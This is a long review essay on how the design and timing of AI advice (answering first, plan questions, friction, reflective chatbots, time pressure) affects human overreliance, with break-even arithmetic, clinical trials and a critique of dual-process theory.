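The simplest remedy to borrow from earlier decision aids is to have people answer first. Hussein Keke and colleagues tested this with 130 people in the UK, using the bat-and-ball puzzle and the Monty Hall problem. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. The contestant can then switch to the remaining door. Switching doubles the chance of winning, but most people think it makes no difference.

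Each puzzle had five possible answers. One group had no help, and another could click on up to three ready-made questions to ChatGPT from the start. The third group saw each puzzle without help, then again with the same questions available. They could skip the unaided answer but did so only once.

| | No help | Help from the start | Answer first, then help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 41 | 39 |
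| Correct before help | – | – | 38% |
| Correct final answers | 33% | 49% | 67% |
| ChatGPT questions opened per person | – | 0.63 | 1.33 |

People who answered before getting ChatGPT's help scored 18 points higher than people who had its help from the start, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 34 points. Because ChatGPT was always right, this result shows that they used good advice better, not that they were better at detecting errors.

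Much of the benefit may have come from getting people to look at the advice at all. The 41 people with help from the start opened only 26 of ChatGPT's answers in total, so at least 15 people never saw any. Those who answered first opened twice as many per person. Hussein Keke and colleagues attribute this to conflict between people's intuitions and ChatGPT's answers, but that can't explain why someone opened their first ChatGPT answer, because they couldn't know it disagreed with them until they had opened it.

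Just seeing a puzzle again might suggest to people that their first answer was wrong, and it gives them another chance to solve it. A group that answered twice without ChatGPT would have shown how much those two things contributed. The researchers also excluded 17 people, including some whose reports of using ChatGPT didn't match their recorded clicks. Only the two groups that had ChatGPT could have such mismatches, so the exclusions may have made those groups less comparable with the one that had no help.

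Answering before seeing the chatbot's answer might help less when the chatbot is as unreliable as Shaw and Nave's, because its tempting wrong answers would often be the same ones people had already given. In Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment, some of the AI's errors matched people's own in this way.

### Questioning the AI's plan

Answering first is less practical when the output is a long document, but many AI tools now show a plan, a list of the steps they will follow, before or alongside a draft. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people find problems with the result.

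The 214 participants reviewed AI-written work on five tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one had irrelevant extra steps. Each draft followed its plan, so it had the same flaw. Participants first rated how ready the work was. They then completed one of four versions of the next step, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it:

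- **Assumptions:** they chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed about the task.
- **What if:** they chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both:** they answered the assumption questions and then the what-if questions.
- **No questions:** they clicked a button to proceed.

Overreliance, which meant accepting a flawed plan or draft, was lowest in the group with assumption questions and highest in the group with what-if questions. Only these two groups differed significantly, so using both kinds of question together brought no significant improvement over either kind alone or no questions. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that assumption questions reduced overreliance most effectively, but the reduction compared with no questions was not significant. What-if questions could also have contributed to the difference by making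 people less likely to notice errors.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, ranks the groups in the opposite order. In it, people who were asked assumption questions gave the least accurate feedback, significantly worse than people who were asked no questions. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe this ranking as consistent with the original one. In the adjusted analysis, people also gave more accurate feedback on flawed work than on sound work, the reverse of the raw results. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had actually predicted inaccurate rather than accurate feedback. It would then be good evidence for assumption questions, although as published it is evidence against them.

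The assumption questions were also more specific. GPT-4o wrote them for each step of each plan and supplied possible answers, while the what-if questions followed a fixed template. People may have benefited from these specific suggestions rather than from thinking about assumptions. Every planted error was in the plan, so any question that drew attention to the plan could have exposed the error. The same questions might not help much with a tool that makes a sensible plan but carries it out badly.

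Interviews with 12 other people show how the questions could help. One participant skimmed a draft without knowing how to begin checking it. The assumption question led them to look at the plan, where they noticed that the AI had assumed access to information the task didn't provide. Other people who had read only the draft also looked at the plan, and many returned to the source material. Some found the what-if questions useful for testing a plan, while others said the questions interrupted their thinking or took more effort than expected.

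Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what worked. In the main experiment, people rated the combination of questions as the most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance. According to the paper's summary, users found the what-if questions more helpful than the assumption questions, but the difference in ratings was not significant. Among the 12 people interviewed, six preferred the assumption questions and four preferred the what-if questions.

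Ghosh and colleagues compare their method with "Lead and Reveal", which Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested on people learning to program. It takes learners through the steps of a solution before showing them the AI's code. Ghosh and colleagues report that it kept people more engaged than the other methods in the 2025 study. Both methods have people examine the approach to a problem before they judge the finished product, which may be more realistic than asking them to produce a complete answer of their own.

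### An extra click for people who don't need help

Designers can also make advice slightly harder to get only for people who probably don't need it. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this selective friction in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*. It resembles FASCAI's metacognitive nudge because it prompts people to compare their own ability with the AI's, but they don't have to answer first.

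The 100 participants first took a quiz with five questions on each of four subjects. They then answered multiple-choice questions on those subjects and could click a button to see a language model's answer. In one group, anyone who had done better than the model on a subject saw a message when they clicked. The message showed their estimated score out of ten next to the model's, and they had to click again to confirm that they wanted the answer.

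| Subject | Model's accuracy | People shown the message (of 53) | People's accuracy: ordinary button → friction group | Estimate of model's accuracy: ordinary button → friction group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy | 30% | 42 | 40% → 46% | 53% → 45% |
| Mathematics | 30% | 49 | 67% → 66% | 63% → 57% |
| Computer science | 60% | 12 | 55% → 58% | 58% → 53% |
| Biology | 90% | 0 | 67% → 67% | 60% → 55% |

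People in the friction group looked at the model's answers less often in every subject, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Collins and colleagues treat this as a benefit, because people did more of the work themselves without doing worse. The evidence that friction reduced overreliance is weaker, because the researchers didn't record what people thought before they clicked, and some participants said they had looked out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had.

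The drop in biology was an unwanted side effect. Nobody saw the message in that subject, and the model was right 90% of the time, so people would have done better by consulting it more. The messages in other subjects seem to have lowered people's opinion of the model in general. This made their estimates more accurate in foreign policy and mathematics, where they had overestimated the model. In biology, they had already underestimated it by 30 points, and the friction group underestimated it by 35.

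This problem could be worse with a general-purpose chatbot, which people use for many subjects in one sitting. A warning about its arithmetic might discourage them from asking about a subject it handles well. The scores in the message may have mattered more than the extra click. Several participants said that learning they were better than the model had discouraged them from using it. Testing the click and the scores separately would show whether people need an obstacle or just better information.

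The model was already old in 2024, and Collins and colleagues had deliberately lowered its accuracy in foreign policy and computer science. With a current model, far fewer people would outperform it on such questions, and a system that followed the same rule would rarely show the message.

### Chatbots that ask questions instead of answering

A chatbot can also slow people down through what it writes. The largest experiment on this here is BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). BIT, the Behavioural Insights Team, began as a British government unit that applied behavioural science to policy. It gave 3,793 adults in the UK and US a series of decisions designed to provoke well-known biases, and randomly assigned them to one of four groups:

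- no chatbot
- an optional chatbot
- a chatbot they had to message at least once before each decision
- a "reflective" chatbot, which they also had to message, with instructions to ask questions rather than give answers

All three chatbots used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reflective one could ask questions such as "What are we assuming is true here from the start?" and explain common decision-making traps.

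One decision tested the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to stick with something because of money already spent. Participants imagined booking a hotel room for a club meeting and then learning that the library was offering a better room for free. Some had paid a non-refundable $300 and others a $30 deposit. Another decision tested outcome bias, the tendency to judge a choice by how it turned out. A taxi driver had taken the more reliable of two routes to the airport, and participants read that the passenger either caught or missed the flight. Outcome bias would lead more people to switch to the less reliable route after the missed flight.

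A third test involved the decoy effect. Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included the print and online editions. Half of them also saw a decoy, the print edition alone at the same high price. The decoy is clearly a bad deal, but it can make the combined subscription look better.

The table shows how far each change in the scenario shifted people's choices, calculated from BIT's regression results. A smaller number means less bias.

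| Shift in choices, in percentage points | No chatbot | Optional | Required, gives answers | Required, asks questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the hotel after paying more | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Took the worse route after a missed flight | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Gave up the cheap subscription when a decoy was present | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |

The required chatbot that gave answers significantly reduced the first two biases. It also greatly reduced anchoring in a question about how many babies are born in the US each day. Seeing a high random number instead of a low one raised the median estimate by about 24,000 without a chatbot and by about 2,000 with this one. The reflective chatbot did not significantly reduce any of the four biases.

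The chatbot that gave answers may not have made people reason better, since it could tell them the library was the better choice. Someone who copied that advice without thinking would look as unbiased as someone who understood it. When participants later faced new sunk-cost and decoy problems without a chatbot, the groups did not differ significantly.

The decoy result shows that poor advice of this kind can make a bias worse. In user testing, BIT found that without the decoy, the chatbot could treat the expensive subscription as a trick and steer people towards the cheap one. With the decoy, it could correctly explain that the extra option was there to make the expensive bundle look attractive, yet still recommend the bundle. Its advice tripled the size of the bias, although nobody had designed it to sell subscriptions. Users who recognised that the explanation was correct might have trusted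 the recommendation even more.

Questions had a different effect in a moral dilemma. Participants judged whether it was acceptable to divert a runaway train so that it killed one person instead of five, and whether it was acceptable to push a man in front of the train to save the five. Far more people approved of diverting the train. BIT measured a gap of about 71 points without a chatbot and 56 points with the reflective one. BIT interprets this to mean that the questions made people notice what the two cases had in common. That would make their judgements more consistent but not necessarily better, because pushing someone may be morally different from diverting a train.

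The reflective chatbot might have failed to reduce the other biases because people didn't do much with its questions. Its users took a median of 9 minutes 48 seconds to finish the survey, against 9 minutes 49 for people required to use the chatbot that gave answers. They might have taken longer if they had thought hard about the questions. The questions were also general, and a person who doesn't realise that money already spent is irrelevant may not discover it by describing what success would look like. Doctors told only to be careful faced a similar problem in the study by Norman and colleagues.

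Participants were also more likely to quit when they had to use a chatbot. In the group without a chatbot, 94% of attentive participants finished, compared with 83% with the optional chatbot, 70% with the required one that gave answers and 65% with the required reflective one. People who quit differed from those who stayed, and BIT calculates that in the worst case this could have greatly weakened or even reversed some of its results. The dropout rate also matters for designers, because people who lose patience with a chatbot's questions can easily switch to one that just answers.

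## When is a quick decision the better one?

Most of the designs described so far slow people down, but a quick decision may be better when the AI is very accurate. Such an AI makes few errors for people to catch, so someone who thinks longer about its advice may be more likely to reject a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Thinking longer also takes time that people could spend on harder cases.

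### The break-even point

For a yes-or-no task, simple arithmetic shows when slowing people down stops paying off. Suppose the AI errs with probability *e*. Slowing down makes people catch an extra share *c* of its errors but reject an extra share *r* of its correct advice. Each error they catch becomes a right answer, and each correct recommendation they reject becomes a wrong one, so accuracy changes by

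*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *r*

and rises only if

*c* ÷ *r* > (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

| AI's error rate | *c* ÷ *r* must exceed | If people catch 30 points more of the errors, they can reject at most this much more correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 10 points |
| 7.5% | about 12 | 2.4 points |
| 1% | 99 | 0.3 points |

This rule comes from a calculation, not an experiment, but it fits the experiments described earlier. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal task, *c* ÷ *r* was about 3.8, just above the required 3, and accuracy rose slightly. For Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists, the ratio was about 2, far below the required 16 or so, and accuracy fell slightly.

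### Costs, time and wrong corrections

The rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong recommendation costs *H*, rejecting a correct one costs *K*, and the delay costs *T* per case, slowing down is worthwhile when

*e* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *r* × *K* + *T*

Suppose an AI reads scans and is wrong 1% of the time, both when it reports cancer and when it reports none. A missed cancer does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary follow-up. When the AI reports no cancer, accepting an error means missing a cancer, so the required ratio falls from 99 to about 5. When it reports cancer, rejecting a correct report means missing a cancer, so the ratio rises to 1,980. A designer with these priorities would slow readers down only when the AI reports no cancer.

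The time a slower decision takes can still outweigh its benefits. Over 1,000 all-clears, catching 30% more errors would find 3 more cancers, while rejecting 2% more correct advice would cause about 20 unnecessary follow-ups. The net benefit is equivalent to avoiding about 40 follow-ups. If each scan takes 30 seconds longer, the extra time totals more than eight hours, which is worthwhile only if avoiding one follow-up is worth at least 12 minutes of a reader's time.

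On questions with more than two possible answers, people can reject a wrong recommendation and still choose a wrong answer. If they then find the right answer only half the time, the required ratio doubles.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to find the right answer when the physician and the AI are both wrong. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. The published counts imply that the physician's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong in 44 of the 736 cases. The physician's final answer was wrong in all 44.

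### People with AI compared with AI alone

Encouraging people to accept an AI's advice quickly looks more attractive if they often reduce the accuracy of an AI that is better than they are. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. Both analyses measure differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

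| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people.

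Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same interface for both. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

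These averages are a poor guide to any one workplace, because results varied greatly between experiments. Comparing the combination with whichever of the two scored higher also puts the combination at a slight disadvantage, since some of the higher scores will be due to luck. The 2026 figure comes from only 171 comparisons in which researchers had also tested the AI alone, and people checked the AI agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage.

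In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the losses may reflect this arrangement more than collaboration in general. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### Clinical studies with language models

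In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the former White House health adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and two co-authors. They argue that when AI alone is consistently better, having people correct its errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". According to epocrates' summary, *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), one of their examples is a trial in which GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians using it. Epocrates also notes that nearly all the evidence comes from written cases and simulations, and that two of the authors have commercial interests in autonomous care.

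A later trial with the same cases suggests that much of that gap came from how physicians used the AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs, point out disagreements and critique each diagnosis. Physicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave a second opinion, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly better than physicians using it in either order.

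Whether physicians saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own made no significant difference to their overall score, but the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most affect a patient, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. This is evidence against assuming that it is always safer to use the AI as a second opinion.

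In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answers, but the counts imply that the AI alone was right 87.5% of the time. Compared with accepting every answer, the physicians' judgement corrected 31 of the AI's 92 errors (34%) but replaced 67 of its 644 correct answers (10%) with wrong ones. The first share is about 3 times the second, so the physicians did show real discernment. But this AI gave seven correct answers for every error, so the ratio had to exceed 7 for their judgement to improve on accepting every answer.

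The gap remains with newer models. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 US generalist physicians wrote management plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but the plans still scored below those of leading models working alone, partly because physicians left out many of the AI's good suggestions. If they had added all of the AI's suggestions to their own, the combined plans would have outscored both the plans they actually wrote and the AI as they had used it. On a task like this, people can accept the AI's suggestions and still contribute by adding what it missed.

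*AI Consilium* (2026) describes reviews from 2026 in which clinicians with language models outperformed clinicians alone on average. The effects varied between models and types of case, and the risk of bias was substantial.

### Advice under time pressure

An emergency doctor may not have time to make a decision, read the AI's advice and then decide again. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, studied this problem with logic puzzles in which people chose medicines for sick aliens based on symptoms and rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one (worth half credit) 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

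In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a countdown and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per patient. Overreliance here means following a wrong or second-best recommendation.

| | Accuracy | Seconds per patient | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clock, no AI | 66% | 86 | – |
| No clock, immediate advice | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| No clock, answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% |
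| Clock, no AI | 51% | 44 | – |
| Clock, immediate advice | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Clock, answer first | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Without time pressure, people performed about equally well whether they saw the advice immediately or only after giving their own answer. Under time pressure, immediate advice made them significantly faster and led to significantly more overreliance, while accuracy was similar. At these speeds, someone with immediate advice could treat about 29 patients in 20 minutes and get 22 right, while someone who answered first could treat about 22 and get 17 right. Immediate advice would also produce more mistakes, about eight compared with five. It would be the better choice unless a mistake did more than about twice as much harm as a correct treatment did good.

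The best design also seemed to depend on the person. In an exploratory analysis of people who received a mixture of designs under time pressure, the half who overrelied most on the AI were right on 55% of hard puzzles with immediate advice and 70% when they answered before seeing the advice. The other half did about as well either way and were faster with immediate advice. People's overreliance in the first ten minutes predicted their overreliance in the next ten, so a system might be able to identify whom to slow down.

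Time pressure can also have lasting effects. In an earlier experiment, 159 people worked alternately with and without a clock. Once they had worked against the clock, they kept up much the same pace without it. If a designer encourages quick decisions during a busy hour, people may keep making them when they have time to think.

Time pressure doesn't always increase reliance on AI. Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit did not make people follow a chatbot's errors noticeably more often. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people gave their own answer first, and giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less. Hurrying may make people stick with whichever answer they already have in mind, their own or the AI's.

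The alien puzzles gave people all the information they needed, so anyone with enough time could check the advice. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people may have thought deliberately throughout because the puzzles were unfamiliar. If so, requiring them to answer before seeing the advice would have helped less.

### Too many interruptions

Slowing down every decision could cause alert fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings after too many unnecessary ones. The ratio required by the break-even rule, (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*, is also the number of correct recommendations for each wrong one. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time and a system interrupts people over every recommendation, 99 interruptions will be over correct advice for each one over an error. People may learn to click through all of them, including those over errors.

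The experiments above were too short to test this, because fatigue with a tool that people use every day could take weeks to develop. Swaroop and colleagues' participants worked for 20 minutes, Chanda and colleagues' for about half an hour, and Everett and colleagues' for an hour.

A system can interrupt less often by alerting users only when it detects a possible problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes AI Consult, a language-model tool at the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health. It runs in the background and checks clinicians' work at key points, such as diagnosis and treatment. Epocrates reports that in a later randomised trial, the tool graded possible problems green, yellow or red and let clinicians decide what to change. The trial involved 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients at 16 clinics.

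According to the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the trial, the tool improved clinical decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes. ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. Failures were so rare that preventing a fifth of them would have helped only about 4 patients in 1,000. The trial compared the tool with no tool, so it can't show whether the colours kept clinicians attentive.

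The physician Sumant Ranji cites this trial in reply to the JAMA essay. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he warns that better scores on measurable steps don't necessarily mean better care. His point applies to the evidence for slowing people down, which also comes mostly from measuring accuracy on set tasks.

### How strongly does AI advice anchor people?

FASCAI's System 1 nudge will produce quick acceptance only if the AI's recommendation anchors people strongly.

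Comparing advice shown immediately with the same advice shown after a person's first answer gives a rough measure of how much the order matters. In Swaroop and colleagues' main experiment, immediate advice raised overreliance by 15 percentage points under time pressure and by 5 points without it, though the 5-point difference could be due to chance. Among Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists, showing the red flag at once roughly doubled its effect. These effects are large enough to matter but far too small to guarantee that people accept the advice. Even with 10 seconds per case, Rastogi and colleagues' participants rejected nearly half of the predictions that the experimenters had reversed.

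Evidence shown with the advice may influence people more than the timing of the advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one citation supported it, and 34% of the time if they thought none did. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases where citations seemed to support the AI, and in 2 of 25 where none did. The researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations, and the second comparison involves few cases. Still, adding citations to speed up acceptance could also make the AI's errors more persuasive.

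An AI can also anchor on a person. When Everett and colleagues had their AI give a second opinion, they gave it the physician's answers along with the case and instructed it to disregard those answers. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when it went second, compared with 3% when it went first. Having the person answer first protects their independence, but an AI that sees their answer may repeat it. A designer could avoid this by having the AI record its opinion before it receives the person's.

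### What quick acceptance overlooks

The break-even rule depends on the AI's error rate, and an AI's past record may not apply to new conditions. Wu and colleagues had physicians change case details in ways that should not have affected the right recommendations, and every model did worse on the altered cases. If a designer believes an AI is wrong 1% of the time but the true figure is 7.5%, the designer will think slowing people down has to meet a ratio of 99 when it only has to meet one of about 12.

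Errors may also cluster in unusual cases. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time overall, but 80% of its errors fall in the 5% of cases that are unusual. It is then wrong on 16% of the unusual cases and about 0.2% of the rest. The required ratio is about 5 for the unusual cases and more than 470 for the others. A single policy based on the average would encourage quick acceptance even in the unusual cases, where checking is most useful. Unusual cases can be hard to recognise, however, because the AI may be just as confident about them.

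Some errors are also hard to catch because they are omissions, which leave no wrong statement to reject. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI recommendations. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, tested whether people notice omissions. Participants planned events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat, with optional advice from GPT-4. The researchers had removed a key step from each AI plan. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice what was missing. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned some of the 300 participants to receive advice. Receiving it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

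If quick acceptance is the right policy for every case, it is unclear what the person contributes. Someone who always accepts the AI's answer adds time without changing the accuracy. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says in Axios's *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop" because health care is delivered to people. That may be a good reason to have a physician talk to the patient and take responsibility, but it doesn't show that the physician's review makes the diagnosis more accurate.

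People can improve accuracy when they bring an independent judgement. UCSF's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* summarises a 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues, who combined separate diagnoses from physicians and five language models on more than 2,000 written cases. The combinations outperformed both physicians and models working alone. If the physicians had quickly accepted the models' diagnoses, there would have been no separate human diagnosis to combine, and this benefit would have been lost. Quick acceptance would also leave a physician accountable for errors they had little opportunity to catch.

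## Do these designs really switch people between two kinds of thinking?

Changing when people see AI advice can change their answers, but there is little direct evidence that it changes the kind of thinking behind them. The usual explanation is that fast and slow thinking are distinct kinds of mental process, and that adding a delay or requiring people to answer before they see the advice moves them from fast thinking to slow. The second claim could be false even if the first is true, and a design could work well even if both are false.

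### Do the features of each system go together?

Psychologists usually describe System 1 as fast, effortless, unconscious and hard to control, and System 2 as slow, effortful, conscious and intentional. Critics object that a single process often has features from both lists. A skilled typist, for example, finds each key with almost no effort but is typing on purpose.

The psychologists Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul made this objection in 2009, and *The Mythical Number Two* (Melnikoff and Bargh, 2018) developed it. Melnikoff and Bargh focus on whether a process is conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable. They argue that nobody has shown that these features correlate and that there are good reasons to think they don't, so psychologists should stop sorting processes into two types.

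In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) accept that the features of each type don't always occur together, but deny that the theory requires them to. They define Type 2 thinking as thinking that needs working memory, the limited store that holds information while someone uses it, and that lets people reason about hypothetical situations. Type 1 processes run automatically when something triggers them and don't need working memory. Speed and most of the other features usually listed are typical of each type, but not required. Evans and Stanovich also stopped using the names System 1 and System 2, because those names suggest that each type is a single system in the brain.

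Some of their best evidence comes from logic problems. In one, people read that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, then judged whether it follows that some addictive things are not cigarettes. It doesn't, but 71% of people accepted invalid conclusions that were believable, like this one, while only 10% accepted invalid conclusions that were hard to believe. When people have to hurry or hold other information in mind, their logic gets worse and their beliefs influence them more. If these conditions simply made the task harder, people should guess more, which would weaken the influence of both logic and belief.

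Evans, Stanovich and three other defenders of dual-process theory replied to Melnikoff and Bargh in 2018 that such a theory needs only one defining feature. In *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a feature that correlated with nothing else would produce no predictions. They also quoted several passages in which the same defenders described one type of thinking as fast and the other as slow. This is a good objection to the 2018 reply, but it is weaker against the 2013 version of the theory, which predicts imperfect correlations.

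Even the 2013 version poses a problem for designers of AI advice. They can control how long someone takes, but Evans and Stanovich warn that a fast response isn't necessarily Type 1. They also point out that people can do Type 2 thinking casually or carefully, so someone who used to skim an AI's explanation and now reads it closely may have become more careful without switching types of thinking.

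### Correct answers are often intuitive

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, questions a different assumption, that some answers are available only through deliberation. Much of his evidence comes from two-response experiments. People first answer a problem under a tight deadline, while remembering something else, or both, so they have little chance to deliberate. They then see the problem again and can take as long as they like.

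Most people who end up with the correct answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, 5 cents, had already given it when answering under pressure. Only some first think of 10 cents and then correct themselves, as the traditional theory predicts for everyone who gets it right. De Neys also cites a large study by Lawson and colleagues (2020), in which limiting deliberation on a range of such tasks reduced accuracy only from 62% to about 52%.

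De Neys acknowledges that nobody can be certain a deadline prevents all deliberation. People may also repeat their first answer just to be consistent. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) suggests checking for this with a separate group that answers only once, without pressure.

If correct intuitions are common, having people answer before they see AI advice could help without making them think harder. They could record a correct first impression before a wrong recommendation displaced it. The mammogram readers in Kunar's study, who gave their first answers in little more than a second, could have benefited this way.

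De Neys also proposes a model of when people start and stop deliberating, building on the three-stage model of Pennycook and colleagues. System 1 produces competing intuitions, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and the person's uncertainty is

*U* = 1 − |strength of one intuition − strength of the other|

A person starts deliberating when uncertainty (*U*) rises above a threshold and stops when it falls back below. Suppose "10 cents" has a strength of 0.8, "5 cents" has 0.6, and the threshold is 0.7. *U* is 0.8, so the person deliberates. De Neys doesn't apply the model to AI advice, but a chatbot that immediately answered "10 cents" might raise that intuition's strength to 0.95. *U* would then fall to 0.65, and the person would accept the wrong answer without further thought. A chatbot that answered "5 cents" could bring the two intuitions closer in strength and so prompt more deliberation.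 To test this, researchers would need a way to measure each intuition's strength.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published De Neys's proposal with 34 commentaries, and the commentators disagreed about how much of the theory to keep. Frankish (2023), in *Toward dual-process theory 3.0*, is sympathetic and would expand System 1's role to sustaining deliberation as well as starting it. Sherman and Klein (2023) think the two-system framework restricts models unnecessarily, and that researchers should test which features each process has. Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, objects that researchers can learn little about how either process works alone from tasks in which the two compete. Research on AI advice has a similar problem, since someone who gives in to a wrong recommendation may have been able to solve the problem without it.

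### What experiments on AI advice have measured

Most of these experiments record whether people were right and whether they agreed with the AI. Hussein Keke and colleagues infer a shift from System 1 to System 2 because people who answered before getting ChatGPT's help improved afterward and opened more of its answers. They acknowledge that they didn't assess this shift directly. Their design resembles a two-response experiment, but they describe no deadline or distracting task for the first answer, so some people may have deliberated before giving it. ChatGPT then gave them the correct answer, which could have raised their scores regardless of how they were thinking.

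Response times are easy to collect but also easy to misread as evidence of System 2 thinking. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) suggests that discussing a decision with an AI might encourage System 2 thinking because it takes longer. But people also take longer when they have more to read or get distracted.

Researchers can learn more from response times by fitting a model of how people reach a decision. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) showed 46 people X-rays with advice about whether a bone was broken. The advice supposedly came from an AI or from other participants. In their model, people gather evidence for agreeing and for disagreeing until one side reaches a threshold. A slower response could mean they gathered evidence more slowly or required more of it.

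People took about 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI's advice than to human advice, although they agreed with both about as often. In the model, they gathered evidence at the same rate but needed more of it before responding. A second experiment, in which the human advice supposedly came from expert radiologists, produced the same pattern. Van Maanen and colleagues interpret this higher threshold for responding as caution. On this account, people slowed down without switching to another kind of thinking. However, a model with one process can fit the data even if people used two.

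The same method could help explain why the timing of advice matters. If answering first makes people more careful, their threshold should rise. If immediate advice anchors them, they should start closer to the AI's answer, before they have considered any evidence.

Eye tracking shows what people look at, so it can help show whether they read an explanation at all. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, had 19 intensive-care physicians treat a mannequin in a simulated hospital room. They chose drug doses, saw an AI's recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and could then change the doses. Their eyes rested on the AI's screen an average of 962 times per scenario when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe.

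Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation rather than the explanations, although the study was too small to rule out a difference there. The physicians evidently noticed something wrong without a delay built into the software, but how much they looked at the screen didn't predict how far the AI influenced their doses. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* also found that unsafe advice attracted more attention. Physicians in that study rejected unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but they didn't reject all the unsafe ones. Noticing a suspicious recommendation and deciding correctly what to do about it are separate steps, and eye tracking measures only part of the first.

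The method closest to Evans and Stanovich's definition is to occupy people's working memory, which researchers could do by having people remember a string of digits while they judge AI advice. This should remove much of a forcing design's benefit if the design works by engaging Type 2 thinking, but the benefit should mostly remain if the design works by recording people's first impressions. Neither Buçinca and colleagues nor Hussein Keke and colleagues included such a test.

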